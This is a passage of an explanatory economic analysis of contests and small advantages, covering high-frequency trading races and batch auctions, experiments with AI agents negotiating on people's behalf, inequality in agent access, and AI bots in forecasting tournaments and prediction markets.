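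A single speed race is close to the limit of very large r, in which the curve becomes a step. The first message wins whether it leads by 5 microseconds or 500, except in the 4 per cent of cases where random delays inside the exchange decide the outcome. As in the market for freely copied albums, an improvement that leaves a firm in second place earns it nothing. But unlike the best singer, who could charge more for each further improvement, the fastest firm gains nothing by becoming faster still.

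Over a year, the contest is less decisive. Different signals reach firms by different routes, so the firm that reacts fastest to a price change in Chicago may not be the fastest to react to one in Frankfurt. If spending slightly more than everyone else guaranteed victory, one firm would have won nearly all the London races instead of 21 per cent. Aquilina and colleagues had no records of what firms spend on speed, so they could not estimate r for a firm's annual budget.

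Speed can also conflict with good judgement. In half the London races, a program that took an extra 50 microseconds to check whether the trade was worth making would have lost its whole lead. More than a fifth of races showed a loss a second later, so better judgement would help, but only if it took almost no time.

### Spending the prize

The same function shows how much rivals spend in total. Suppose N equal firms compete for a prize V. Each keeps spending until the last pound raises its expected prize by exactly one pound. At that point every firm's chance of winning is 1/N, and putting this into the slope above gives each firm's spending as

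x = r · V · (N − 1) / N².

Together the firms spend

r · (N − 1) / N

of the prize. The next table shows what this means for a prize of £60 million, roughly the yearly total in Britain, when r is 1.

| Number of firms | Each spends | Each wins, on average | Each keeps | Share of the prize spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £15 million | £30 million | £15 million | 50% |
| 6 | £8.3 million | £10 million | £1.7 million | 83% |
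| 20 | £2.85 million | £3 million | £0.15 million | 95% |

With six firms, a firm that stopped investing would give up £10 million a year in winnings, so investing looks very rewarding. But after paying for its equipment, each firm keeps only a sixth of that amount.

The formula works only for moderate values of r. Two firms would together spend as much as the prize is worth at r = 2, and six would do so at r = 1.2. Above these values no level of spending is stable, as Lazear and Rosen also found for contests with too little luck.

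When r is very large, a firm does best to make its spending unpredictable. Suppose two firms compete to be first, which is worth £60 million, and one is equally likely to spend any amount from nothing to £60 million. If the other spends £20 million, it wins a third of the time, so its expected prize is also £20 million. Its expected prize equals its spending at any other amount up to £60 million, so it can do no better than choose at random as well. On average the two firms together spend the full £60 million, so their average net gain is zero.

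Real firms differ, and a small difference matters a great deal in such a decisive contest. If one of the two firms could reach any given speed for 10 per cent less than its rival, it would keep £6 million on average, while the rival would still average nothing. Aquilina and colleagues cite a study of Swedish data by Baron and others, which found that faster high-frequency firms earned significantly more from trading than slower ones. Those trading profits don't show how much the firms had left after paying for their speed.

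Budish and colleagues theorize that firms invest in fast technology until its total cost equals the total prize, and that ordinary investors pay for it. Market makers expect to lose money to snipers, so they charge everyone a little more. Aquilina and colleagues estimate from the London data that an investor who trades £1 million outside the races pays market makers about £320, of which about £53 covers the market makers' losses in races.

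Some of what trading firms spend on speed is income for exchanges, which rent out space beside their computers and sell their fastest data feeds. This reduces the waste, but it also gives exchanges a reason to keep the race going.

### Auctions in place of races

Budish and colleagues propose ending the race with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the trades together at the one price that balances supply and demand. Orders that arrived earlier in the interval would have no advantage over later ones.

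In the example at the start of this section, suppose three firms want the 100 shares in the stale offer at £10.01, and the market maker fails to withdraw it in time. Since being first no longer helps, the firms must outbid each other, which raises the price to about £10.03. The market maker sells at that price without a loss, and the winning firm gains almost nothing.

A small lead can still matter if news comes just before an interval ends, so that only the fastest firm has time to respond. With intervals of a tenth of a second, a lead of 10 microseconds would matter for about one piece of news in ten thousand. If the total prize is £60 million a year, that lead would be worth at most about £6,000 a year. The value of a lead would also rise in proportion to its length, instead of jumping as soon as a firm moves in front. It could then be worthwhile for a firm to spend several thousand microseconds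 on a better estimate of the price, a delay that would lose it almost every trade in today's race.

Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. The estimate ranges from 7 to 42 per cent depending on how strictly a race is defined. They assume that competition makes market makers pass on all their savings. Budish, Cramton and Shim also told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, that batching would make markets more stable. They wrote that continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast, whereas auctions give computers time to keep up.

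Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it has made trading cheaper and markets more efficient. Aquilina and colleagues agree that trading costs fell as markets became electronic, but note that most of the fall came in the early years, before firms were competing over microseconds. Batch auctions would keep computerised trading and remove only the reward for being slightly faster.

A more serious objection is that the problem may be too small to justify rebuilding every exchange. The cost to investors is about 0.005 per cent of what they trade, and Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary savers need not worry about it. But a pension fund that trades billions of pounds' worth of shares would lose a substantial sum at that rate.

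Changing one exchange at a time is also difficult. An investor who wants to trade immediately can go to a competitor that still trades continuously, and firms that have paid for speed have good reason to prefer that competitor. If prices elsewhere keep moving during the interval, traders may wait until the last moment to send their orders. The race would then move to the end of each interval, although a lead of a few microseconds would seldom affect the outcome.

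Several exchanges have proposed a smaller change called a speed bump, which delays some messages by a fixed time. If buy orders must wait a few milliseconds and cancellations do not, the market maker in the example has time to withdraw its stale offer. The delay also lets market makers avoid trading with investors who have useful information about a company, which reduces the reward for finding that information. Aquilina and colleagues reported in 2021 that regulators had no broad consensus on what to do.

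Few exchanges have adopted batch auctions. The stock exchange operator Cboe has run very short auctions in Europe since 2015, but it runs them alongside continuous trading, where the speed race continues. In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading.

The London figures describe 2015, and firms have become faster since then. Repeating the study elsewhere requires records of failed messages. Aquilina and colleagues reported that most regulators did not collect these records and that exchanges kept them inconsistently.

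## AI agents that bargain for people

Someone who bargains slightly better usually gets only a slightly better deal, whereas in a speed race the firm that comes second gets nothing, however close it was. Two people haggling over a used bicycle, for example, can settle on any price that suits them both, so the better bargainer may gain only a dollar or two. When people have AI agents haggle for them, the result depends partly on which agent each person has.

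Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reports that agents for Bank of New York Mellon and Microsoft haggled over the price of US government bonds, and people then approved the trade. Neither case shows what a better agent would have earned. Measuring that would require giving similar people agents of different quality and comparing the results.

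### Four copies of one market

The AI company Anthropic ran such a comparison in December 2025. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in its San Francisco office let its model Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what style. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents then advertised goods, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

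Anthropic ran four separate markets at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned which market was real only after they had answered a survey. It was one of the two that used only Opus. Agents in that market had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods.

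The table compares people represented by Opus with people represented by Haiku.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling a given item | 6.6 percentage points higher | No, narrowly |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
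| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

The two price differences were about 13 and 12 per cent of the mean price of $20.05, or 22 and 20 per cent of the median of $12.00. The agents made 782 deals across the four markets, an average of 5.7 purchases and sales per person in each market. At that rate, the better prices from having Opus instead of Haiku were worth about $14.50 per person. Two additional deals are also a large difference when the average is 5.7, though some may have come at the expense of other participants who wanted the same goods.

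Much of the price advantage from using a stronger model disappears when both sides use one. Anthropic estimates that replacing Haiku with Opus raises an item's price by $2.68 when the seller switches and lowers it by $2.45 when the buyer does, so the price would rise by only 23 cents if both switched. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimate for a given item, presumably because the two kinds of pairing traded different goods.

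Anthropic chose the models at random, but not who traded with whom. It warns that its price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade cheap goods with colleagues, and some told their agents to be nice. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells both models and benefits if customers believe a stronger model will get them better deals.

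### A disadvantage that people did not notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Twenty-eight of them had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen ranked the Opus result higher, and 11 the Haiku result. If people had no real preference between the two, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

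They also rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents.

Someone whose agent sells a lamp for $15 does not find out that another agent would have got $18, whereas a golfer can see from the leaderboard how many strokes she lost by. Even when participants saw all four results, they were comparing different collections of goods, and getting something they really wanted could easily matter more than a few dollars. People who cannot see such a difference may never learn that their agent is worse, and they have little reason to pay for a better one.

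### Trading books with limited knowledge

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade on their behalf. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how well each agent understood its user's taste.

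When an agent had to say which of two books from a set of ten its user would prefer, it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. But a better negotiator can still buy its user the wrong book. In the earlier experiment, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The benefit of a better model therefore depends partly on how much its user tells it.

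### The joint gain and its division

A better agent can increase the total value of a trade or take a larger share of that value for its user. In Project Deal, the same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Suppose the owner would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. The trade then creates a joint gain of $50 at either price. At $38 the seller gets $8 and the buyer $42, and at $65 the seller gets $35 and the buyer $15. The better agent earned its user $27 more, all at the buyer's expense. But if the agents had failed to agree, the whole $50 would have been lost.

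Business contracts usually cover more than price, so a good negotiator has more ways to increase the joint gain. Suppose a supplier makes an item for $4 and a shop can sell 100 at $10 each. A contract for 100 items creates a joint gain of $600, while a contract for 60 creates only $360. The total payment determines how the two sides split the gain.

Liang and Xu tested AI agents on contracts of this kind, in which the buyer knew more than the seller about likely demand. They ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in three tiers of capability. The agents almost always reached agreement. Baseline models achieved 91.0 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, mid-tier models 96.4 per cent and flagship models 98.9 per cent.

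Moving from the lowest tier to the middle one added 5.4 percentage points, and moving from the middle tier to the flagship models added 2.5. Tiers only rank the models, so the two steps may not be equal improvements in capability. But the flagship models are only 1.1 points below the maximum, so better models can add very little to the joint gain from these contracts.

Avoiding bad contracts follows the same pattern. Baseline models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, mid-tier models in 0.6 per cent and flagship models in none. At these rates, over 1,000 negotiations, moving from baseline to mid-tier would prevent 186 bad contracts, and moving from mid-tier to flagship would prevent the remaining 6.

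These efficiency figures don't include value lost to delay. The agents took about three rounds of offers on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have taken 1.25. Flagship models took half a round longer than baseline models. If each round after the first destroyed a tenth of the remaining value, the flagship models' advantage over the baseline would shrink from 7.9 points to about 2. Delay may matter much less between agents that can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat their own calculation of the loss as a stress test.

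### Patience and the choice of supplier

Capability had much less influence on how the two sides divided the gain. Liang and Xu told both agents how much of a deal's value each would lose with every round of delay. These patience settings explained 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce. The model's capability, the buyer's level of demand and the choice of who made the first offer together explained the other 10 per cent.

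Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model of 1982 shows why patience is so powerful. Two agents, A and B, take turns to propose how to divide one dollar. With each round of delay, A's gain keeps only a fraction a of its value and B's gain a fraction b. Let x be the share that A keeps when A proposes, and y the share that B keeps when B proposes. A has to offer B just as much as B could get by refusing and making the next proposal, and the same holds in reverse:

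1 − x = b · y and 1 − y = a · x.

Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − b) / (1 − ab).

If each side's gain keeps 90 per cent of its value each round, A gets 53 per cent of the dollar. If only A's gain keeps 95 per cent instead, A gets 69 per cent, and if it keeps 99 per cent, A gets 92 per cent. A small difference in patience therefore brings a large reward, and over this range each extra percentage point kept adds more to A's share than the one before.

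A user needs no skill to create this advantage, only a change to one number in the agent's instructions. Liang and Xu point out that this number need not match how much delay really harms the user. But the other side can change its number too, and when both sides' gains keep 99 per cent of their value, the split returns to almost exactly half each. The agents in the experiment also knew each other's settings, whereas a real seller might not believe a buyer's agent that claimed to be in no hurry.

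The split of the gain also depended on which company made the model. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer got 40 per cent of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When flagship models from different companies met, Google's Gemini took 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. Qwen, though highly capable, kept only 27 per cent as a seller, the worst result of any flagship.

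Among models from the same company, the stronger one took a larger share of the gain. Against a seller using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a buyer using the same model got 37.9 per cent of the gain, and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its result may not hold between companies. Liang and Xu conclude that more capable models reliably create more value, but do not reliably win a larger share of it from another company's model.

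### How much the instructions matter

The effect of patience seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the choice of model matters more than the instructions. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining got no clear benefit. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant difference. But with only 69 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale was 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points for Opus. Neither effect was statistically significant.

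Telling an agent to be tough, or to talk like a weary cowboy as one participant did, mainly changes its manner, while a patience setting changes which offers it should accept.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, found that the results AI agents get in negotiations depend heavily on who writes their instructions. People wrote their own instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and the researchers compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's. When the researchers matched each agent with different opponents, its results reflected who had written its instructions.

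A person's personality and gender helped predict how well their agent did, although the agent had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those found when people bargained directly. *Agentic Interactions* uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue what its user wants, and finds that people differed considerably in it.

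Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat at odds with such research. The results may differ because the experiments varied the instructions to different degrees. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in much the same way and Anthropic prepared the instructions, which probably removed many of the differences that would have appeared if people had written their own. Liang and Xu also mention an open competition in which 286 people designed agents for more than 180,000 negotiations, and the strategy in the instructions was a central influence on the results. If everybody uses the same model, any remaining advantage has to come from instructions and information.

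### More than two levels

Project Deal shows that a better model can earn its user more, but it does not show that returns rise with each further improvement. Opus earned its user $14.50 more than Haiku. Suppose a third model were halfway between them in ability. If it earned its user $3 more than Haiku, the second half of the improvement would be worth $11.50 and returns would be rising. If it earned $12 more, the second half would be worth only $2.50 and returns would be falling. Distinguishing these cases requires results from models at three or more levels of ability.

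Liang and Xu's three model tiers are enough to show that the joint gain levels off. They provide weaker evidence about how the two sides divide that gain, because when both sides use models of the same tier, each improvement also strengthens the opponent. The opponent has to stay the same to isolate the return to one side.

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each, against a simulated opponent that followed fixed rules. The model had to infer the opponent's price limit, urgency and bargaining style from its offers and messages. In some negotiations no price could suit both sides, so the right decision was to walk away.

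The leading models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, but they still differed in how much of the joint gain they captured. Better bargaining can therefore still increase what a model gains, even when it has little room left to improve at reaching deals.

Thirteen models would be enough to trace a curve if one could place them on a scale of running cost, or of ability measured separately from their bargaining results. Those results are the reward, so they can't also be the measure of skill. Using a fixed opponent also leaves out how a rival might respond by buying a better agent.

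In a single trade, the returns to a better agent must eventually fall. The seller of the bicycle can get at most $80, however clever her agent is, so improving an agent that already gets her $75 can add no more than $5. Returns could keep rising only if better agents found more trades or handled larger ones. A 1 per cent better price is worth 20 cents on a $20 lamp and $4,000 on a $400,000 house. The people with the most at stake therefore have the most reason to pay for a slightly better agent, just as large firms have the most reason to pay for a slightly better chief executive. Unlike a chief executive, an agent can serve any number of users at once.

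### Knowing what the other side wants

Better thinking should help a negotiator work out what the other side values and trade it for something she values more. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do this. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each agent had private weights for these terms. In some negotiations, the researchers gave the buyer, the seller or both a list of the other side's priorities. They ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

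Agents that received the list correctly identified the other side's priorities early in their written reasoning, but they did not reliably benefit from this knowledge. When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse than with no list, and the buyer did better. The seller's agent often used what it knew to please the buyer and asked for too little in return.

The information slightly increased the joint gain. Cosentino and colleagues scored each side's result from 0, for the worst deal it could accept, to 1, for its ideal deal. The two scores added up to an average of 1.096 when neither side had information and 1.148 when both did. Sellers as a group still did worse than with no information, so buyers gained more than the total increase.

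The first price that either agent proposed influenced the final agreement much more than the agents' priorities did. Something similar may have happened in Project Deal, where Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35. Cosentino and colleagues also made agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

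These experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may make better use of what they know. Zhang and colleagues provide a way to check this. They first let an agent infer the opponent's hidden characteristics, then give it the correct probabilities, and finally tell it the truth. If its average profit were $40, $44 and $52 in these three cases, and the best possible strategy would earn $70, then having the correct probabilities would add only $4. A model that improved only at reading its opponent would therefore earn its user very little more. Knowing the truth would add another $8, and the remaining $18 would be lost because the agent fails to act well on what it knows.

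### Unequal access to agents

If better agents get better terms, people who can afford them may gain at the expense of people who cannot. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in *Agentic Inequality*. They distinguish three ways access can differ: whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They consider agents different from earlier technology because a user can delegate work to many at once and one person's agents may compete directly with another's.

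Running more agents helps, but each additional agent often adds less. Suppose a buyer wants an item for which sellers' prices are spread evenly between $15 and $25. An agent that gets one quote pays $20 on average. The lowest of four quotes averages $17, the lowest of nine $16, and the lowest of 99 $15.10. Sharp and colleagues note that the gains can shrink steeply when agents are very alike, because their work overlaps. Several different cheap agents may sometimes do better than one expensive agent.

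Several forces could widen the gaps. Companies may charge more for agents that plan better or work more reliably. Large firms can use their own data to improve their agents, attract customers and collect still more data. Firms that control databases and payment systems can decide whose agents may connect to them. Buyers may also concentrate on one slightly better agent, though that is a separate question about competition between AI models.

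Other forces could narrow the gaps. As computing gets cheaper, small businesses may be able to afford work that once took a large staff, and consumers' agents could compare prices and expose misleading offers. Sharp and colleagues suggest that a "good-enough" tier of models may serve most purposes where the gains from better models taper off.

Whether a mid-tier agent is good enough depends on whether a better one would increase the joint gain or take a larger share of it. Liang and Xu's mid-tier models achieved most of the possible joint gain and rarely accepted a contract that lost money, which supports the view that such an agent is enough. But a user whose agent secures 96 per cent of the joint gain may still do badly if the other side's agent takes most of it. Project Deal supports the more pessimistic view, although it compared only Anthropic's smallest model with its best, and a model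 in between might have closed most of the gap.

The design of a market can also reduce the advantage of a better negotiator. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that trade between agents could increase inequality, and consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. In one common kind of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An agent then does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to its user, and skill at haggling gives it no advantage. The agent still has to know that value, and Project Swap suggests that agents often know little about it.

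Sharp and colleagues propose measuring how many people at each income level use agents, how far free agents lag behind premium ones on standard tests, and how well agents of different quality do against each other. Their argument would be stronger if wealthier people used better agents, and if those agents kept winning better terms from cheaper ones, even when the purchases were large or the agents ran on different companies' models. If people with free agents paid about the same prices as people with premium ones, differences in quality would matter little, though people without any agent could still be at a disadvantage.

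## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

People and AI systems that forecast well can earn money from that skill in two ways. In a forecasting tournament, they state how likely various events are, and the organiser awards prizes for accuracy. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 per cent. A tournament organiser can choose how steeply prizes rise with accuracy, whereas a trader's profit is limited by the size of other people's mistakes.

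### Prizes for squared scores

Metaculus, a forecasting website, scores forecasters against each other using the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. A forecaster's "peer score" is 100 times the average difference between her logarithm and everyone else's. Suppose three people give an event chances of 80, 60 and 50 per cent, and it happens. Their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. The scores on each question add up to zero, so an outcome that surprises everyone equally lowers nobody's score, just as bad weather in a golf tournament doesn't change the rankings if it affects all players equally.

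According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site adds up each forecaster's peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares of these totals. Forecasters with negative totals get nothing, and Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50. The margin between contestants affects their pay, so these tournaments are not rank-order tournaments.

Suppose three forecasters finish with 300, 200 and 100 points, everyone else has a negative total, and the prize pool is $1,400. The last column of the table shows what 50 more points would be worth to each of the three if the other two kept the same scores.

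| Total score | Share of the pool | Prize | Gain from 50 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 64% | $900 | $94 |
| 200 | 29% | $400 | $138 |
| 100 | 7% | $100 | $107 |

The leader has three times as many points as the third forecaster and nine times as much money, but she would gain the least from more points. The rule has the same form as Tullock's contest function with r = 2 and points in place of spending. Each extra point therefore earns more than the last until a forecaster has a quarter of the pool, and less after that.

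In large tournaments, even the winner may receive less than a quarter of the prize pool. In an earlier contest for AI bots on Metaculus, the winner scored 3,833 points and received $4,477 of a $30,000 pool, while the runner-up scored 3,424 and received $3,572. The winner scored 12 per cent more points than the runner-up and received 25 per cent more money. Another 100 points would have earned the winner about $200 more and the bot in 11th place about $105 more.

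Metaculus chose this steepness deliberately. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that prizes proportional to scores would have left everyone with a very small share. The previous rule used an exponential function and gave the best forecaster 41 per cent of the pool on average. Squaring the scores instead reduced that to 21 per cent. Under the old rule, a single user sometimes won over 90 per cent, and Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* reports that this discouraged people who had fallen behind.

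Squaring scores also rewards luck. A forecaster who is certain to score 100 points has a squared score of 10,000. If she instead gambles on extreme probabilities and is equally likely to score 0 or 200, her average score is still 100, but her average squared score is 20,000. Metaculus considers the rule essentially sound when a tournament has enough independent questions. Good and bad luck then largely cancel out, while exaggerated forecasts keep losing points on average.

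### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. His bot beat those of four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

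Liang's victory earned him no prize money because Metaculus (2026) lets bots enter the Cup but not win prizes. The human entrants shared the $5,000. His bot was also leading a separate contest for AIs with a $50,000 prize pool.

The Hindustan Times gives the order of finish but not the scores, so it is unclear how narrowly the bot won. Hundreds of forecasters entered, but probably few competed throughout. In the spring Cup, for example, only 54 of 1,130 human entrants forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026). Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the start-ups, compares such results to exhibition matches.

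A more controlled comparison found almost no difference between humans and AIs. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94 per cent of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the individual rankings, four professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

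Liang's low budget suggests that spending more on a bot does not necessarily improve it much. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring contest for AIs, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. But such bots rely on language models that AI companies have spent enormous sums developing and that anyone can use for a small fee. The hobbyists' success shows only that it is cheap to build a good bot on top of an existing model.

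### Why trading profit has a ceiling

A forecaster can do well in a tournament by copying an accurate market price, but to make money in the market she has to know something the price does not reflect.

The difference matters for claims about AI forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with people with outstanding forecasting records. On questions taken from prediction platforms, one AI system ranked above these people's median forecast. But forecasters on this benchmark can see the market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of tests, he found none that reliably beat it.

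Even a trader whose estimate is more accurate than the market price can earn only a limited amount. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and she correctly judges it to be worth 54. Each contract she buys raises the price by 0.001 cents, so after 4,000 contracts the price reaches 54 and she stops. She has paid an average of 52 cents per contract, so she expects a profit of 2 cents on each, or $80 in total.

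In general, if she expects the contract to be worth m cents more than its price and each purchase raises the price by b, her expected profit from buying q contracts is

m · q − b · q² / 2.

This is largest when q = m/b, where it equals m²/(2b). Now let s be the standard deviation of the market's error, meaning the gap between the price and the probability that the best possible forecaster would give. If the trader can predict a share h of the variance of that error, the average value of m² is h · s², and her expected profit per market is

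h · s² / (2b).

The table shows this profit when b is 0.001 cents.

| Market's typical error (s) | Trader predicts 20% of the variance | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $25 | $62.50 | $125 |
| 2.5 cents | $6.25 | $15.63 | $31.25 |
| 1 cent | $1 | $2.50 | $5 |

Profit rises in proportion to h, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. If each doubling of the trader's computing budget halved the part she cannot predict, each doubling would add half as much profit as the one before. In the top row, the first doubling from h = 0 would add $62.50, the second $31.25 and the third about $15.60.

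Someone who secretly knew the outcome could earn far more. If the price was 50 cents and she knew the event would happen, she could buy until the price reached $1 and make $12,500. Better reasoning alone cannot make a forecaster certain of an outcome that still depends on chance.

Better rivals reduce the most a trader can earn because their trades correct the price before she trades. If they halve the typical pricing error from 5 cents to 2.5, a trader who predicted 20 per cent of the variance in the errors must now predict 80 per cent to earn the same $25. The remaining errors may also be harder to predict, because rivals are likely to correct the most predictable ones first.

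Trading costs matter most to traders with a small advantage. Suppose fees and the gap between buying and selling prices cost 2 cents a contract. The trader who has found an error of 4 cents stops after 2,000 contracts and makes $20 instead of $80. With an error of 2 cents or less, she cannot profit. Returns can therefore rise at first, as a forecaster becomes good enough to cover her costs, and fall later as she runs out of errors to find.

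A trader can get around the ceiling in any one market by trading in many. The Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch, the start-up whose bot came fifth in the Cup, had made 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, an American prediction market. That is about $6,000, more than the Cup's whole prize pool.

### Why informed traders must keep some profit

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect everything anyone could find out as long as information costs something. If they did, nobody could recover the cost of research, so people would stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect what they might have found. By this argument, even if AI makes forecasting much better and cheaper, prices will not become perfect and profits will not disappear while information still costs something.

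Prices must therefore remain wrong by just enough for traders to recover the cost of the research that corrects them. Suppose it costs $10 to research a market well enough to predict 20 per cent of the variance. With the same b as before, the profit covers this cost only when the typical error is at least about 3.2 cents. When errors are larger, more people do research and the errors shrink, while some people stop when errors are smaller. If AI reduces the cost to $1, the typical error can fall to 1 cent.

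In this example, cheaper research makes prices more accurate but leaves the ordinary informed trader no better off, because her trading gains fall along with her costs. Only a trader with lower costs than her rivals makes a profit after paying for research. If she could do the $10 research for $4, she would keep $6 until others learned to do it for $4 too.

Before fees, one trader's gain on a prediction market is another's loss. Informed traders therefore need others who trade for fun, to insure themselves against an event, or because they overrate their own judgement. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen predicts that AI systems will soon dominate these markets and that ordinary investors may no longer profit. If those investors then leave, the AI systems will be able to win money only from each other.

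### AI traders with different pieces of the answer

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested how AI traders affect one another's profits. In each market, three agents, each with private information, traded a contract that paid either 1 or 0. Their combined information was enough to determine the payout. An agent that saw another buying could infer that the buyer had favorable information, combine this with its own, and trade on both.

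An automatic market maker set the prices and paid each agent according to how much her trades raised the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The group's total payout therefore has a fixed maximum. If the first agent moves the correct answer's price from 50 to 80 cents, she earns 47 units (in hundredths of a logarithm), and only 22 remain for the others.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, most of them small or inexpensive. In the two easier kinds of market, the median final price gave the correct answer a probability of almost 100 per cent. That probability fell to 73 per cent in the third kind and to 50 per cent, no better than chance, in the hardest, where agents had to reason about what others knew about what others knew. People usually fail at about the same depth of reasoning.

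An agent's profits rose with its own score on a general index of model ability and fell as the average score of its group rose. This fits the idea that better rivals leave less to earn. The index does not test reasoning about other people's knowledge, so any link between its scores and profits is a little surprising.

In April Galanis ran another 576 markets with three of the strongest models then available, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better than the earlier models in the three easier kinds of market. In the hardest kind, they found the answer no more often, but prices moved close to the wrong answer less often and stayed near 50 cents instead.

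### Six models with $10,000 each

Real markets have trading costs and human opponents. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and all six lost money. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, could search the web, and decided whether to trade.

| Model | Return | Settled bets won | Trades |
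|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | 361 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | 424 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | 452 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | 886 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | 664 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 129 |

According to the study, some models did better than others mainly because they were more accurate. The two least accurate models lost the most, but the model that lost least ranked fourth in accuracy. If accuracy were unrelated to returns, the two rankings would still agree at least this well about 9 per cent of the time.

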